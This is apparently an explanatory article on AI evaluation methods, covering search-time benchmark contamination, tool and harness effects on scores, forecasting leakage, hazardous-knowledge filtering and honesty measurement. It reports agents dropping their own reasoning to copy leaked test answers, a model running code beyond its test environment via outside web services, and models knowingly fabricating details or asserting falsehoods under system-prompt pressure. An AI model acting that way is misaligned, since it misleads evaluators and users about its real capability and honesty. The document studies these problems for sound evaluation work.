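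## Test answers found on the web during the test

Search-time contamination occurs when an assistant retrieves material derived from a test while taking that test. Even if the assistant cites a page that it used and that supports its answer, the tester can still draw the wrong conclusion, because the page may be a copy of the test.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) gave this problem its name. In one of the paper's examples, an agent from Perplexity worked on a question from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard even for specialists. The agent reached its own answer, then found a copy of the exam on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. The copy listed a different answer, and the agent gave that one instead. A comparison of closed-book and open-book scores would count this as a gain from search.

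### How it differs from leaks into training

Contamination more often means that test questions were in the training data. The model may then answer them from its weights, so turning search off doesn't help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a possible case. Without tools, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% on 49 mathematics problems drawn from paper abstracts that appeared in June 2026. The model's knowledge cutoff is also June 2026, so its training data may include some of those abstracts, and Anthropic hasn't checked.

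Search-time contamination depends on what the search tool can find on the day of the test. A copy of a test uploaded tonight can raise tomorrow's scores, even for a model that finished training before the test existed. Search-time contamination is easier to detect than training contamination, because a complete tool log lists the copy's address, while outsiders can seldom inspect a company's training data. A copy that stays online may also end up in the next model's training data.

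### Copies of tests on Hugging Face

Han and colleagues tested three Perplexity agents in May and June 2025: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. Besides HLE, they used SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that they ran four times. They counted a question as contaminated if the address of any retrieved page contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

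On HLE, each agent retrieved such a page for about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA.

This detector misses copies on other websites and copies under other names. For HLE it looked for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete", so it would flag a sports dataset with that word in its address. The address also doesn't show that the agent saw the entry for its own question, although agents sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had found the answer in a dataset.

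HLE and GPQA were already gated on Hugging Face, so users needed permission to open them. But anyone with access can upload an open copy, and such copies caused the leaks that Han and colleagues found.

Han and colleagues also tested agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. They suspect that those companies' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The leak rate may therefore depend as much on the search tool as on the model. These agents could still have found copies of the test answers on other sites.

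### Were the leaked questions just easier?

On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was over 10 percentage points higher on contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research's was over 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro got every contaminated question right, about 7 points above their accuracy on the rest. On GPQA, accuracy was no higher on contaminated questions and was sometimes slightly lower.

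These comparisons measure the effect of the leak only if the two groups of questions are equally difficult. The leaked questions may be harder, because an agent stuck on a hard question may run more searches and so have more chances to find a copy. Suppose the agent would get 40% of the leaked questions right without the leak, and 60% of the others. If the leak raises the 40% to 60%, the two groups have the same score and the leak seems to have had no effect.

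Han and colleagues avoided this assumption by blocking Hugging Face and rerunning the contaminated questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, apparently meaning percentage points. The rerun also showed an effect on Sonar Deep Research's GPQA answers that had not appeared in the comparison between groups. Because the rerun used the same questions, it is much stronger evidence than that comparison that the copies raised accuracy.

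The rerun isn't a perfect measure either. Blocking the whole site also removes pages unrelated to the test, which could make the drop too large. The agent may also find another copy elsewhere, which would make the drop too small. A tester could correct for the first problem by also blocking the site on questions where the agent hadn't found a copy, and subtracting any drop on those.

### Five search conditions

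Han and colleagues then ran the benchmarks under five conditions, using filters that Perplexity offers developers.

| Condition | What the agent can retrieve | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Anything the search tool finds | The score a tester would normally report |
| No search | Nothing | Compared with the default, the total effect of retrieval, legitimate or not |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything except Hugging Face | Compared with the default, the contribution of that site |
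| Hugging Face only | Nothing except Hugging Face | Compared with no search, roughly the most that site alone could add |
| Date limit | Pages dated before the benchmark's release | Compared with the default, the contribution of later pages, including copies and discussions of the test |

Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE and more than doubled it on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face lowered scores by much less, as one would expect, since searches had found copies there for only 1% to 3% of the questions. Most of the benefit of search therefore came from other websites. Some of those pages may also have contained test questions, but this experiment can't distinguish them from ordinary pages about the subject.

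The date limit also lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, though they stayed well above the scores without search. The drop suggests that pages published after the benchmarks had helped. Such pages include copies of the test, but also new research that a good search agent should find.

GPQA scores barely changed between conditions. The agents could apparently answer most of the questions from their weights and by reasoning, so a GPQA score with search on is a poor measure of how well an agent searches.

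### Three grades of leakage

A Hugging Face address doesn't show whether the agent saw the name of a benchmark, the question or the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, separate these possibilities and use a different detector for each:

- Benchmark metadata leakage occurs when a search returns an address that points to a benchmark or an exam site. The detector compares each address with a list of patterns.
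- Question-context leakage occurs when the retrieved text contains the question's wording, or the passage its author worked from, but not the answer. The detector finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share and divides its length by the length of the question.
- Explicit answer leakage occurs when the retrieved text contains both the question and the right answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the text and flags it only if a long stretch matches the question word for word and the answer appears with it.

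The researchers checked the explicit-answer detector by hand on two medical benchmarks. On MedQA, about 95% of the cases it flagged were real, but they didn't look for cases it had missed. On part of Medbullets, every flagged case was real and the detector found 83.3% of the real cases. That figure comes from very few examples, since the detector flagged only ten search steps in the whole benchmark.

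Wang and colleagues give no such figures for the other two detectors, and the metadata one probably flags too much. Its patterns include the words "test" and "question", so it could count a hospital's page about a blood test as leakage.

The main experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent that records its searches in full, on six sets of medical or scientific questions. In the table below, "answer retrieved" means explicit answer leakage. The last column is the score on all questions minus the score on questions without metadata leakage.

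| Benchmark | Questions | Answer retrieved | Score on all questions (%) | Score without metadata leakage (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 87.3 | 90.2 | −2.9 |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 94.9 | 94.2 | +0.6 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 76.2 | 74.4 | +1.8 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 91.3 | 92.8 | −1.5 |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 24.8 | 20.8 | +4.1 |
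| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 40.6 | 37.6 | +3.0 |

MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams and circulate widely on revision sites and forums, which is probably why the agent could retrieve the answers to almost a quarter of them.

### What the 4% figure measures

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%. They probably took this figure from the 4.1-point difference on the HLE subset, which it matches. If so, the figure is weak evidence of inflation.

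The agent retrieved the answer to only three of the 149 questions. Even if it would otherwise have missed all three, retrieving those answers could have raised its score by only 2 percentage points. Any further inflation would have to come from pages that didn't contain the answer. Three questions had question-context leakage alone, and the agent got none of them right. Chance could also easily produce the difference between 16 right answers out of 77 without metadata leakage and 21 out of 72 with it.

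The same subtraction gives a negative number for MedMCQA, where answers leaked most often. That number is better explained by the groups differing in difficulty than by leaks making the agent worse. Wang and colleagues state that they assume comparable difficulty, but their results make the assumption hard to accept.

They also compared the agent's answers to the same question from one search step to the next. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right in 19% of cases at the step where it retrieved a leaked answer and in 79% at the next step. On MedQA, accuracy rose from 8% to 90%. There was no such effect when the agent saw only a benchmark's web address. Part of the rise after a leak comes from counting steps without any answer as wrong, since the agent may simply have been closer to giving an answer by the next step. But given the size of the rise, and transcripts in which the agent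 drops its line of reasoning for the leaked answer, it is very likely that the leaks often determined what it answered.

### Leaks in commercial agents

Wang and colleagues gave three commercial agents the first 100 MedQA questions and checked the pages the agents visited. Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the questions, Step Deep Research for 9, and Valyu Deep Research for none.

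Gemini's high leak rate hardly affected its score, which was 99% with search and 97% without, because it could answer nearly all the questions without searching. A leak rate therefore can't be used to estimate how much leaks inflate a score. The 60 pages still matter for source attribution, because a tester can't tell whether Gemini answered those questions from its weights or from the page.

Valyu's result seems to reflect where it searches. It draws on curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, rather than mainly on the open web. The researchers therefore tested it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, which they describe as built from PubMed abstracts. This time Valyu's leak rate was high, although the paper reports it as 78% in one place and 65 out of 100 in another.

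It's debatable whether this second result is contamination. Han and colleagues' definition covers material derived from the test, but PubMedQA was itself derived from the articles. A doctor who asks a research question wants the assistant to find the study that answers it, so finding the study is a shortcut only if the tester wants to know whether the model can work out the answer itself. Question-context leakage is ambiguous in the same way, because it includes finding the article behind a question.

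### How a small leak can change a ranking

Let *c* be the share of questions with a leak, *a* the accuracy on those questions with the leak available, and *b* the accuracy on the same questions with the leak blocked. The leak then raises the overall score by

*c* × (*a* − *b*)

If Han and colleagues' drop of 15 points applies to HLE, the Hugging Face copies added about 0.034 × 15, or half a point, to the HLE score. The researchers point out that OpenAI's o3 beat its o4-mini on HLE by only 2.2 points. Half a point wouldn't reverse that order, but it could change the ranking of models with closer scores.

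The effect can be larger on a hard test, because an agent has more wrong answers to correct. Suppose agent A would score 27% without leaks and agent B would score 25%. B's search tool finds a site with the answers to 3.4% of the questions, and B copies the answer every time. If B would otherwise have got a quarter of those questions right, the leaked answers add 0.034 × 75, or about 2.6 points, to its score. If A's search tool can't read the site, A stays at 27% and B moves ahead.

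Leaks affect a ranking more when they help some agents more than others, and the rates of 60%, 9% and 0% on MedQA show how much agents can differ. On 2,500 questions, a score of 25% has a standard error of about 0.9 points from the choice of questions alone, so a lead of half a point is doubtful even without leaks. A larger test would shrink that error but wouldn't remove the advantage from leaks.

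On MedMCQA, the agent got about 95% of the 507 questions with leaked answers right, compared with 85% of the others. With search off, it got 72% of the whole set right. If it would have got between 72% and 85% of the leaked questions right with the answers hidden, the formula implies that the leaks added roughly 2.4 to 5.6 points to its overall score. MedMCQA, which has the most negative difference in the table, may therefore have had the greatest inflation. Running the 507 questions again with the leaked pages blocked would show how much the leaks added, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

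### Blocklists and rescoring

The simplest remedy is to stop the search tool from returning known copies. For its HLE tests with tools, Anthropic blocks sources known to discuss the exam, both in search results and when the model opens a page. The list published with the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 results has 73 entries, including Hugging Face and what appear to be seven mirrors of it, web archives, individual posts on X and part of the shopping site AliExpress. Anthropic also blocks translation and page-conversion services, which an agent could use to read a blocked page at a different address.

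The length of the list shows how hard it is to keep up, since someone has to find a copy before adding it and a new one can appear the next day. Broad entries can also interfere with the test itself. Blocking all of Hugging Face probably does little harm to a chemistry test, but it would distort a test of how well an assistant answers questions about AI models.

As a second check, Anthropic has Claude Opus 5 review every transcript and flag any in which the model seems to have retrieved an answer from a source specific to HLE. Anthropic regrades confirmed cases as incorrect. The section on HLE doesn't give the number of regraded answers or the reviewer's error rate, so readers can't judge how many leaks remain.

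Anthropic used the same combination of blocking, review and regrading for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises the company's tests of the model. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The tools included code execution, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to search.

Regrading a leaked answer as incorrect removes the reward for copying, but the model might have got the question right without the leak. If a reviewer flags 25 of 2,500 answers and the model would have got half of them right anyway, the final score is half a percentage point too low. Regrading therefore penalises agents whose search tools find more copies. Blocking the newly discovered source and running those questions again would be fairer.

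Anthropic also lets the model open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results. It introduced this limit as a security measure after finding that a model could use outside web services to run its own code beyond the test environment. The limit should also reduce contamination, because the model can't open a dataset whose address it remembers from training unless it comes up in a search.

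### Date filters

Testers can use a date filter without first finding the copies. If a benchmark came out on 1 March, they can restrict the search to pages from February or earlier. Han and colleagues used this method, but Perplexity told them that its filter relies on the metadata of the pages it indexes. The filter may let undated pages through, and it can also wrongly exclude older pages. Even a correct date may refer to the first version of a page that someone has since updated. Forecasting tests that hide later news in this way have the same weakness.

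Date filters also do little to block answers to benchmarks made from existing material. Revision sites may have published an exam question and its answer long before researchers included the question in MedMCQA. For questions about current events, a filter would remove the pages the assistant needs.

### Fixed collections and private questions

Wang and colleagues recommend an isolated sandbox where all agents search the same collection of documents. A tester can then look for copies once, before the test, and every agent has the same chance of finding any that remain. BrowseComp-Plus works similarly. The drawback is that the result doesn't describe the product, as with any search tool the tester supplies. The collection also has to be independent of the test, as Valyu's result on PubMedQA shows.

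Another approach is to keep the questions off the web. Gating slows their spread, but the open copies of HLE and GPQA show that one careless user can defeat it. Many datasets also contain a canary string, distinctive text that lets AI developers find the dataset in their training data and remove it. Han and colleagues found that many copies on Hugging Face lacked the string, and that some people had removed it from HLE and GPQA.

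Fully private questions offer better protection, but a tester still has to send them to the company that runs the model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention requirement would have exposed its private questions. A search agent also puts parts of a question into its queries, which may go to another company. Private questions also make it harder for outsiders to check the answer key.

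### Publishing the search logs

Both research groups want evaluators to disclose more about how agents searched. With the queries, web addresses and retrieved text, an outsider could look for copies that the original tester missed and recalculate the score. Wang and colleagues could do this in detail for Tongyi DeepResearch, but for the commercial agents they had only the final answers, summaries and visited addresses.

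Published logs can become a new source of leaks because they contain the questions and often the answers. Han and colleagues warn of this and blacked out the answer in their illustrated example. They also released their complete experiment logs on Hugging Face. An evaluator could reduce the risk by publishing the web addresses and scores and giving the retrieved text only to auditors who agree not to repost it.

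## Capability claims about the model and about the product

Even when no answers have leaked, a test score can support a claim about the product without supporting the same claim about the model. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 60.9% without them. The higher score measures the model together with a search engine and software for running code, while the lower one is closer to what the model can do from its weights.

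### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

The table gives each developer's own results. The DeepSeek figures come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which tracks published scores.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |

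Opus 5 outscores DeepSeek's model by 13.9 points when neither has tools and by 3.6 points when both do. A buyer who reads DeepSeek's score with tools (60.0%) in one place and Opus 5's score without tools (56.6%) in another could wrongly conclude that DeepSeek's model is 3.4 points ahead. The buyer would be crediting DeepSeek's weights with the points its tools added.

Readers can easily make this mistake when a table has gaps. Anthropic's table has no HLE scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so a reader might fill in a figure from elsewhere without checking whether the model used tools. Public leaderboards also differ on whether they allow tools. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* exists because the official leaderboard excludes them, so a model could correctly rank first on one and not the other.

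Which column is relevant depends on how someone will use the model. DeepSeek publishes its model's weights, so a company could run the model on its own servers with no internet connection. The 60.0% figure would be far too optimistic for that company, while 42.7% would be too pessimistic for one that plans to attach a good search tool.

Scores with tools are not fully comparable with each other either. DeepSeek doesn't specify its tools, so the 17.3 points could come from search, running code or partly from leaked answers. Anthropic's two system cards also describe slightly different tests. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic doesn't mention the limit on opening pages that it used for Fable 5.1, and it names the older Opus 4.8 as the transcript reviewer. These differences probably matter little, but Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by only 1.4 points with tools.

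HLE tests reasoning as well as stored knowledge, so the column without tools measures both. The tools include code execution as well as search, so a third configuration, with code execution but no search, would show how much of the difference between the columns comes from retrieval.

A score can also rise because a developer trained the model differently. Wang and colleagues tested Tongyi DeepResearch with and without search, and compared it with its base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. On MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions, the base model scored 21.8%, the agent without search 28.5% and the agent with search 40.6%. The extra training accounts for about 7 of the 19 points gained, and search for about 12. On the easier MedQA, search accounts for only about 2 of the 8 points gained. An evaluator who compared only the base model with the finished agent would attribute the gains from training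 to search as well.

Wang and colleagues make a similar jump in their own introduction. Grok 4 scored 25.4% on HLE without web access and 38.6% with it, and Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4%, which they describe as nearly doubling the original score. Only the first two scores compare the same model with and without the web. Grok 4 Heavy uses several agents in parallel, so the rest of the increase may have nothing to do with retrieval.

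For the newest models, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on HLE-Diamond, a related test. This ranking supports a claim about the models' weights only if both models answered without tools.

### Scores that depend on other software or another model

The harness, the software that passes a test to a model and carries out the model's actions, can matter more than any search tool. According to EconoTimes (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, and recorded 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter from OpenAI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights the 99.9%.

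The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, makes the opposite mistake by crediting only the harness. OpenAI's harness could not have solved the puzzles without the model, and the 62.7% score also depends on a harness. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other models that used the same standard software. The higher one is good evidence of what Astra can do with software designed for it, which is useful to customers who can get that software.

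Sometimes a second model answers part of the test. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flag a message, Anthropic can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with this fallback on and recorded fallbacks in about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions. Fable 5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, with a score of 64.9. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's rank fell significantly when evaluators counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

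On HLE, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and scored 53%. If that score includes the fallback answers, Opus 4.8 supplied between 0 and 9 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 itself answered between 44% and 53% of the questions correctly. Fable 5 might have been able to answer some of the questions it refused, so even this range may understate the model's own capability.

The more often a test triggers the safeguards, the less certain its result is as a measure of the model's own capability. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 science and engineering tasks, Anthropic reports 44.4% for Opus 5, 37.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.7% for Fable 5. The safeguards passed some of the work to Opus 4.8 in 26% of Fable 5's trials and 4% of Opus 5's. GPT-5.6 Sol had no fallback. If the fallback lowered Fable 5's success rate on the affected trials by 15 points, that would account for the whole gap between it and GPT-5.6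 Sol. The results are a fair measure of what Fable 5's users get on such tasks, but weak evidence that its weights are less capable.

Anthropic also sells the same weights as two products, Fable and Mythos, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the previous generation, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical tasks. The difference is only about twice its standard error, so chance may explain part of it. The rest must come from something other than the weights, most likely the safeguards.

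Some scores describe a product that the public can't use yet. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on BrowseComp with an unreleased effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons, and ran the comparison models at their maximum setting. The highest score, 93.6%, came from a team of ten copies of the model in a pre-release configuration, so it doesn't apply to a user who sends a question to one copy. The best single copy scored about 3 points lower.

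Effort settings can also differ within one launch table. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, notes that on a coding test Anthropic compared Fable 5.2 at its second-highest effort setting with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Fable 5.2 led by 49.1% to 41.1%, but the table doesn't show how much of that lead would remain at equal effort.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

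Forecasting tests ask a model for the probability of a future event. Because outcomes can take months or years, researchers often run a backtest. They ask about past events, tell the model to answer as of an earlier date and compare its forecasts with what happened. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that information from after that date can get into such tests in many ways, and that researchers should be careful about concluding that models match human forecasters.

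One way the answer can leak into a forecast is through the weights. Suppose a tester asks for the probability, as of October 2025, that a candidate will win an election the following month. Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so it may have learned the result in training. Telling it to forget everything after October is unlikely to be enough, since models only sometimes follow instructions about which source to use. A model with an earlier cutoff would be a better choice, if the published cutoff is accurate.

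The other main way is through search. A date filter may admit the updated pages mentioned earlier, or an old article with newer headlines beside it. Search rankings can also reveal later information, even when the pages themselves contain none. If a little-known candidate won, search engines may now rank old articles about that candidate higher than they did before the vote.

The choice of questions can also leak information, which Paleka and colleagues call logical leakage. Suppose that in December 2026 a tester collects questions from 2025 whose answers are now known, and one asks whether a certain minister will resign before 2030. Unless the minister died in office, the answer must be "yes", because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2030. A model could get such questions right by always answering "yes".

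Even a few leaks can change the conclusion. Researchers often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a system's honest forecasts average 0.20, but on a quarter of the questions it finds the outcome and scores almost zero. Its overall score is then about 0.75 × 0.20, or 0.15. If human forecasters scored 0.17 on the same questions, the system would seem to beat them, although its honest forecasts are worse.

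A leak-free score can still mislead. Paleka and colleagues warn that a system may copy human forecasts, which it could find in the odds on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The score would then partly measure the bettors' skill. A user who just wants good odds might not mind, but the score would be weak evidence of how well the model would forecast an event that nobody had bet on.

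To test the weights, an evaluator needs to turn search off and ask about events that happened after the model's training ended. To test the model's use of evidence, the evaluator can give it an archive of pages saved before each question's date. Neither test measures the product as people use it, with a live search engine. The best way to test the product is to record its forecasts about future events and wait for the outcomes. The assistant can use anything it finds on the day of the forecast, because a user would want it to take the latest news into account.

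For other tests too, calling problems "new" is useful only alongside each model's training cutoff. Anthropic also gave Opus 5 the 49 mathematics problems from June 2026 because they came after its cutoff, whereas Mythos 5.1 may have seen some of them in training. Without tools, Opus 5 scored 90.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3%, a difference of one answer out of 196. One or two leaked answers could explain that lead, so the Opus 5 score is the safer evidence of mathematical ability.

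### Removing hazardous knowledge from the weights

For safety claims, a low score may be the goal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer could keep a model from learning hazardous biology by removing the relevant text before training. The researchers filtered the training text in several stages and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on what remained. These models lacked much of the knowledge that the researchers used as a stand-in for biological weapons expertise, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

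The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models could withstand when developers had added safeguards only after the main training. But the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt.

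In this study, filtering removed knowledge from the weights without removing the general ability to read and apply a text. A low closed-book score for a filtered model is therefore good evidence that a user can't easily get the information from the weights. An assistant with search may still retrieve and explain that information, so the score is poor evidence of what the assistant can tell a user. The models were small by current standards. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from general scientific knowledge, so its developer would need to repeat the test.

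A low closed-book score can also come from refusals. To measure what the weights hold, an evaluator should test a version trained to help with every request, which usually only the developer has. Anthropic tested such a version of Opus 5 on running online influence campaigns and found it well below the level needed to run one autonomously. The released version refused the tasks, which is evidence about its behaviour but wouldn't by itself have shown that the capability was missing.

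To make a safety claim about a product with search, the evaluator has to test it with search on. Comparing that result with the closed-book one shows where the risk comes from. If the product gives hazardous help only with search on, the operator could filter the results, but filtering won't be enough if it gives the same help with search off.

### Hosted services and open weights

An operator that hosts a model can put protections around it. For biological and chemical risks, Anthropic lists classifiers that check conversations as they happen, controls on who gets exemptions, a reward programme for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the weights. The system prompt can also help. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where its system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. The operator can change any of these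 protections after release if a new problem appears.

A developer that releases the weights gives up most of its control over how the model is used, and it can't take the copies back. Anyone with a copy can delete the system prompt, leave out the classifiers, attach an unfiltered search tool or train the model further. A safety test of the developer's own app is therefore weak evidence of the risk of releasing the weights, because the people of most concern would not use the app.

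For models with open weights, filtering the training data is more useful than a classifier because users can't simply switch filtering off. The resistance to further training in O'Brien and colleagues' study is important for the same reason. Their result with information in the prompt also matters, since an open model's user can supply any document. Evaluators therefore need to find out how much the model helps someone who already has the documents, for example by comparing people who have only the documents with people who also have the model.

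For a hosted service, the evaluator mainly needs to know what users can obtain despite the protections. Knowledge in the weights still matters, because someone may bypass a classifier or steal the weights. But if the protections work, a hosted model that scores high on a closed-book test of hazardous knowledge may pose less risk than an open-weight model that scores somewhat lower.

### What a capability report should state

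Readers can tell which claims a score supports only if the evaluator reports how the test worked. A capability report should include:

- The exact model version, the date of the test and whether the public can use the same configuration.
- Every tool the model had, listed by name, since "with tools" can mean search, code execution or both. For search, this includes the search engine and its settings.
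- The system prompt, harness, effort setting, number of agents and number of attempts.
- The model's knowledge cutoff, the dates of the questions and any date limit on search.
- Blocked sites and the number of answers that the evaluator regraded because of leaks. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the HLE score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved check flagged three more cases of cheating, and recorded the change in the system card.
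- The number of refusals and of answers from a fallback model, with the score counted both ways.
- Who or what graded the answers. On DRACO, a test of research reports, Anthropic notes that changing the model that grades can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the order of the systems stays the same.
- Closed-book and open-book scores side by side, from the same questions and with the same instructions. If the open-book test includes code execution, the closed-book test should include it too, so that search is the only difference.

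## How the source of an answer changes honesty results

An assistant can be wrong without being dishonest, and it can give a right answer while misleading the user about how it got there. Accuracy is how often its answers are right. Calibration is how well its confidence matches its accuracy, so a calibrated assistant is right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. Honesty means not asserting what one takes to be false, so judging it requires knowing what the assistant took to be true as well as what it wrote.

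The MASK benchmark records a model's stated belief under neutral conditions, then compares it with what the model says under pressure from the user or the system prompt. On the 904 public prompts, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 lied slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, but less often than the other models in the comparison. A model with many false beliefs could still get a perfect score, because MASK measures only whether the model sticks to its beliefs.

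### One wrong year, five explanations

Suppose an assistant tells a user that the Sydney Opera House opened in 1971, two years too early. The table gives five possible causes.

| Why the assistant answered 1971 | Was it honest? | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| It answers 1971 every time it is asked closed-book | Yes | The weights hold a false date |
| Its closed-book answers vary between several years | Not if it presents 1971 as certain while taking it to be a guess | Poor calibration |
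| A retrieved page gives 1971, and it reports what the page says | Yes | The search returned a bad page |
| A retrieved page gives 1973, but it cites the page for 1971 | Only if it misread the page | It misreports its source |
| The system prompt tells it to say 1971, although it answers 1973 closed-book | No | It follows an instruction to assert a falsehood |

If the evaluator sees only the answer, all five look the same. Repeated closed-book runs help separate the first two, and the text of the retrieved page separates the third from the fourth. Identifying the fifth requires the system prompt, which outsiders often can't read.

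The third verdict also depends on the model's parametric knowledge. If the model consistently answers 1973 closed-book, its reply should arguably have told the user that the page looked wrong. Luo and colleagues found that replies often omit such warnings. But there may have been good reason to rely on the page over the model's parametric knowledge, so a missing warning alone doesn't prove dishonesty.

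The wording of the system prompt also affects honesty results. The model may accept the date if the operator writes "The Opera House opened in 1971", but if the prompt is "Tell users it opened in 1971", it may repeat a date it takes to be false. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows system prompts that ask it to assert known falsehoods that it judges to be low-harm. A tester who couldn't see such a prompt might attribute the false answer to the model's weights.

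Developers can sometimes look inside the model for evidence of what it took to be true. Anthropic used a tool that translates Opus 5's internal activity into short descriptions, and found cases where the model internally represented details as fabricated while inventing them, which suggests these weren't simply honest mistakes. But Anthropic looked mainly at an early version of the model and at transcripts that monitors had already flagged, so the finding doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

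### Error rates with search on and off

AI companies usually report factual errors as a hallucination rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines this as the share of an answer's factual claims that contain an error. The measure doesn't distinguish a false claim the model invented from one it copied from a web page.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 with search on and off because ChatGPT has search on by default, while many API requests don't use it. The prompts came from two benchmarks, LongFact (questions about concepts and about specific people, places and things) and FActScore (requests for biographies). The table shows the percentage of claims that were wrong, taken from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

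| Test | GPT-5 Thinking, search on | GPT-5 Thinking, search off | o3, search on | o3, search off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.7 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| LongFact, specific subjects | 0.8 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| FActScore, biographies | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 24.2 |

Search made the largest difference for biographies. o3's error rate was 20.5 points higher than GPT-5's with search off, but only 4.7 points higher with search on. A tester who left search on would therefore see much less of the difference in what the models know on their own.

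A low error rate per claim can still mean errors in many answers. If a biography contains 50 claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 39% of biographies will contain at least one error. At 3.7% per claim, about 85% will. Errors probably cluster in answers about obscure people, which would lower these shares.

The grading may also be biased towards answers based on search, because OpenAI had o3 check the claims with its own browsing tool. If GPT-5 copied an error from a popular page, o3 might find the same page and mark the claim as true. Invented facts are less likely to have a page that supports them.

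Some tasks depend much more on search. According to an extract from *Nature* published by Human Progress, GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong in a test where it had to cite academic papers without internet access. In the same extract, the older GPT-4o has an error rate of 1.1% on LongFact's specific subjects with search off, slightly below GPT-5's 1.4%.

Error rates from different tests aren't comparable. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays reporting by Mashable, gives OpenAI's average rates as 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The rate for GPT-5.2 was lower with web browsing. OpenAI had reported rates of 0.7% to 3.7% for GPT-5 at its launch, but the later test used prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, so the higher rate doesn't show that GPT-5 had become far less accurate. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports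 a rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events.

OpenAI's newer tests concentrate on difficult cases. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results on three sets: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations where users had reported errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. OpenAI warns that these rates don't show how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in ordinary use.

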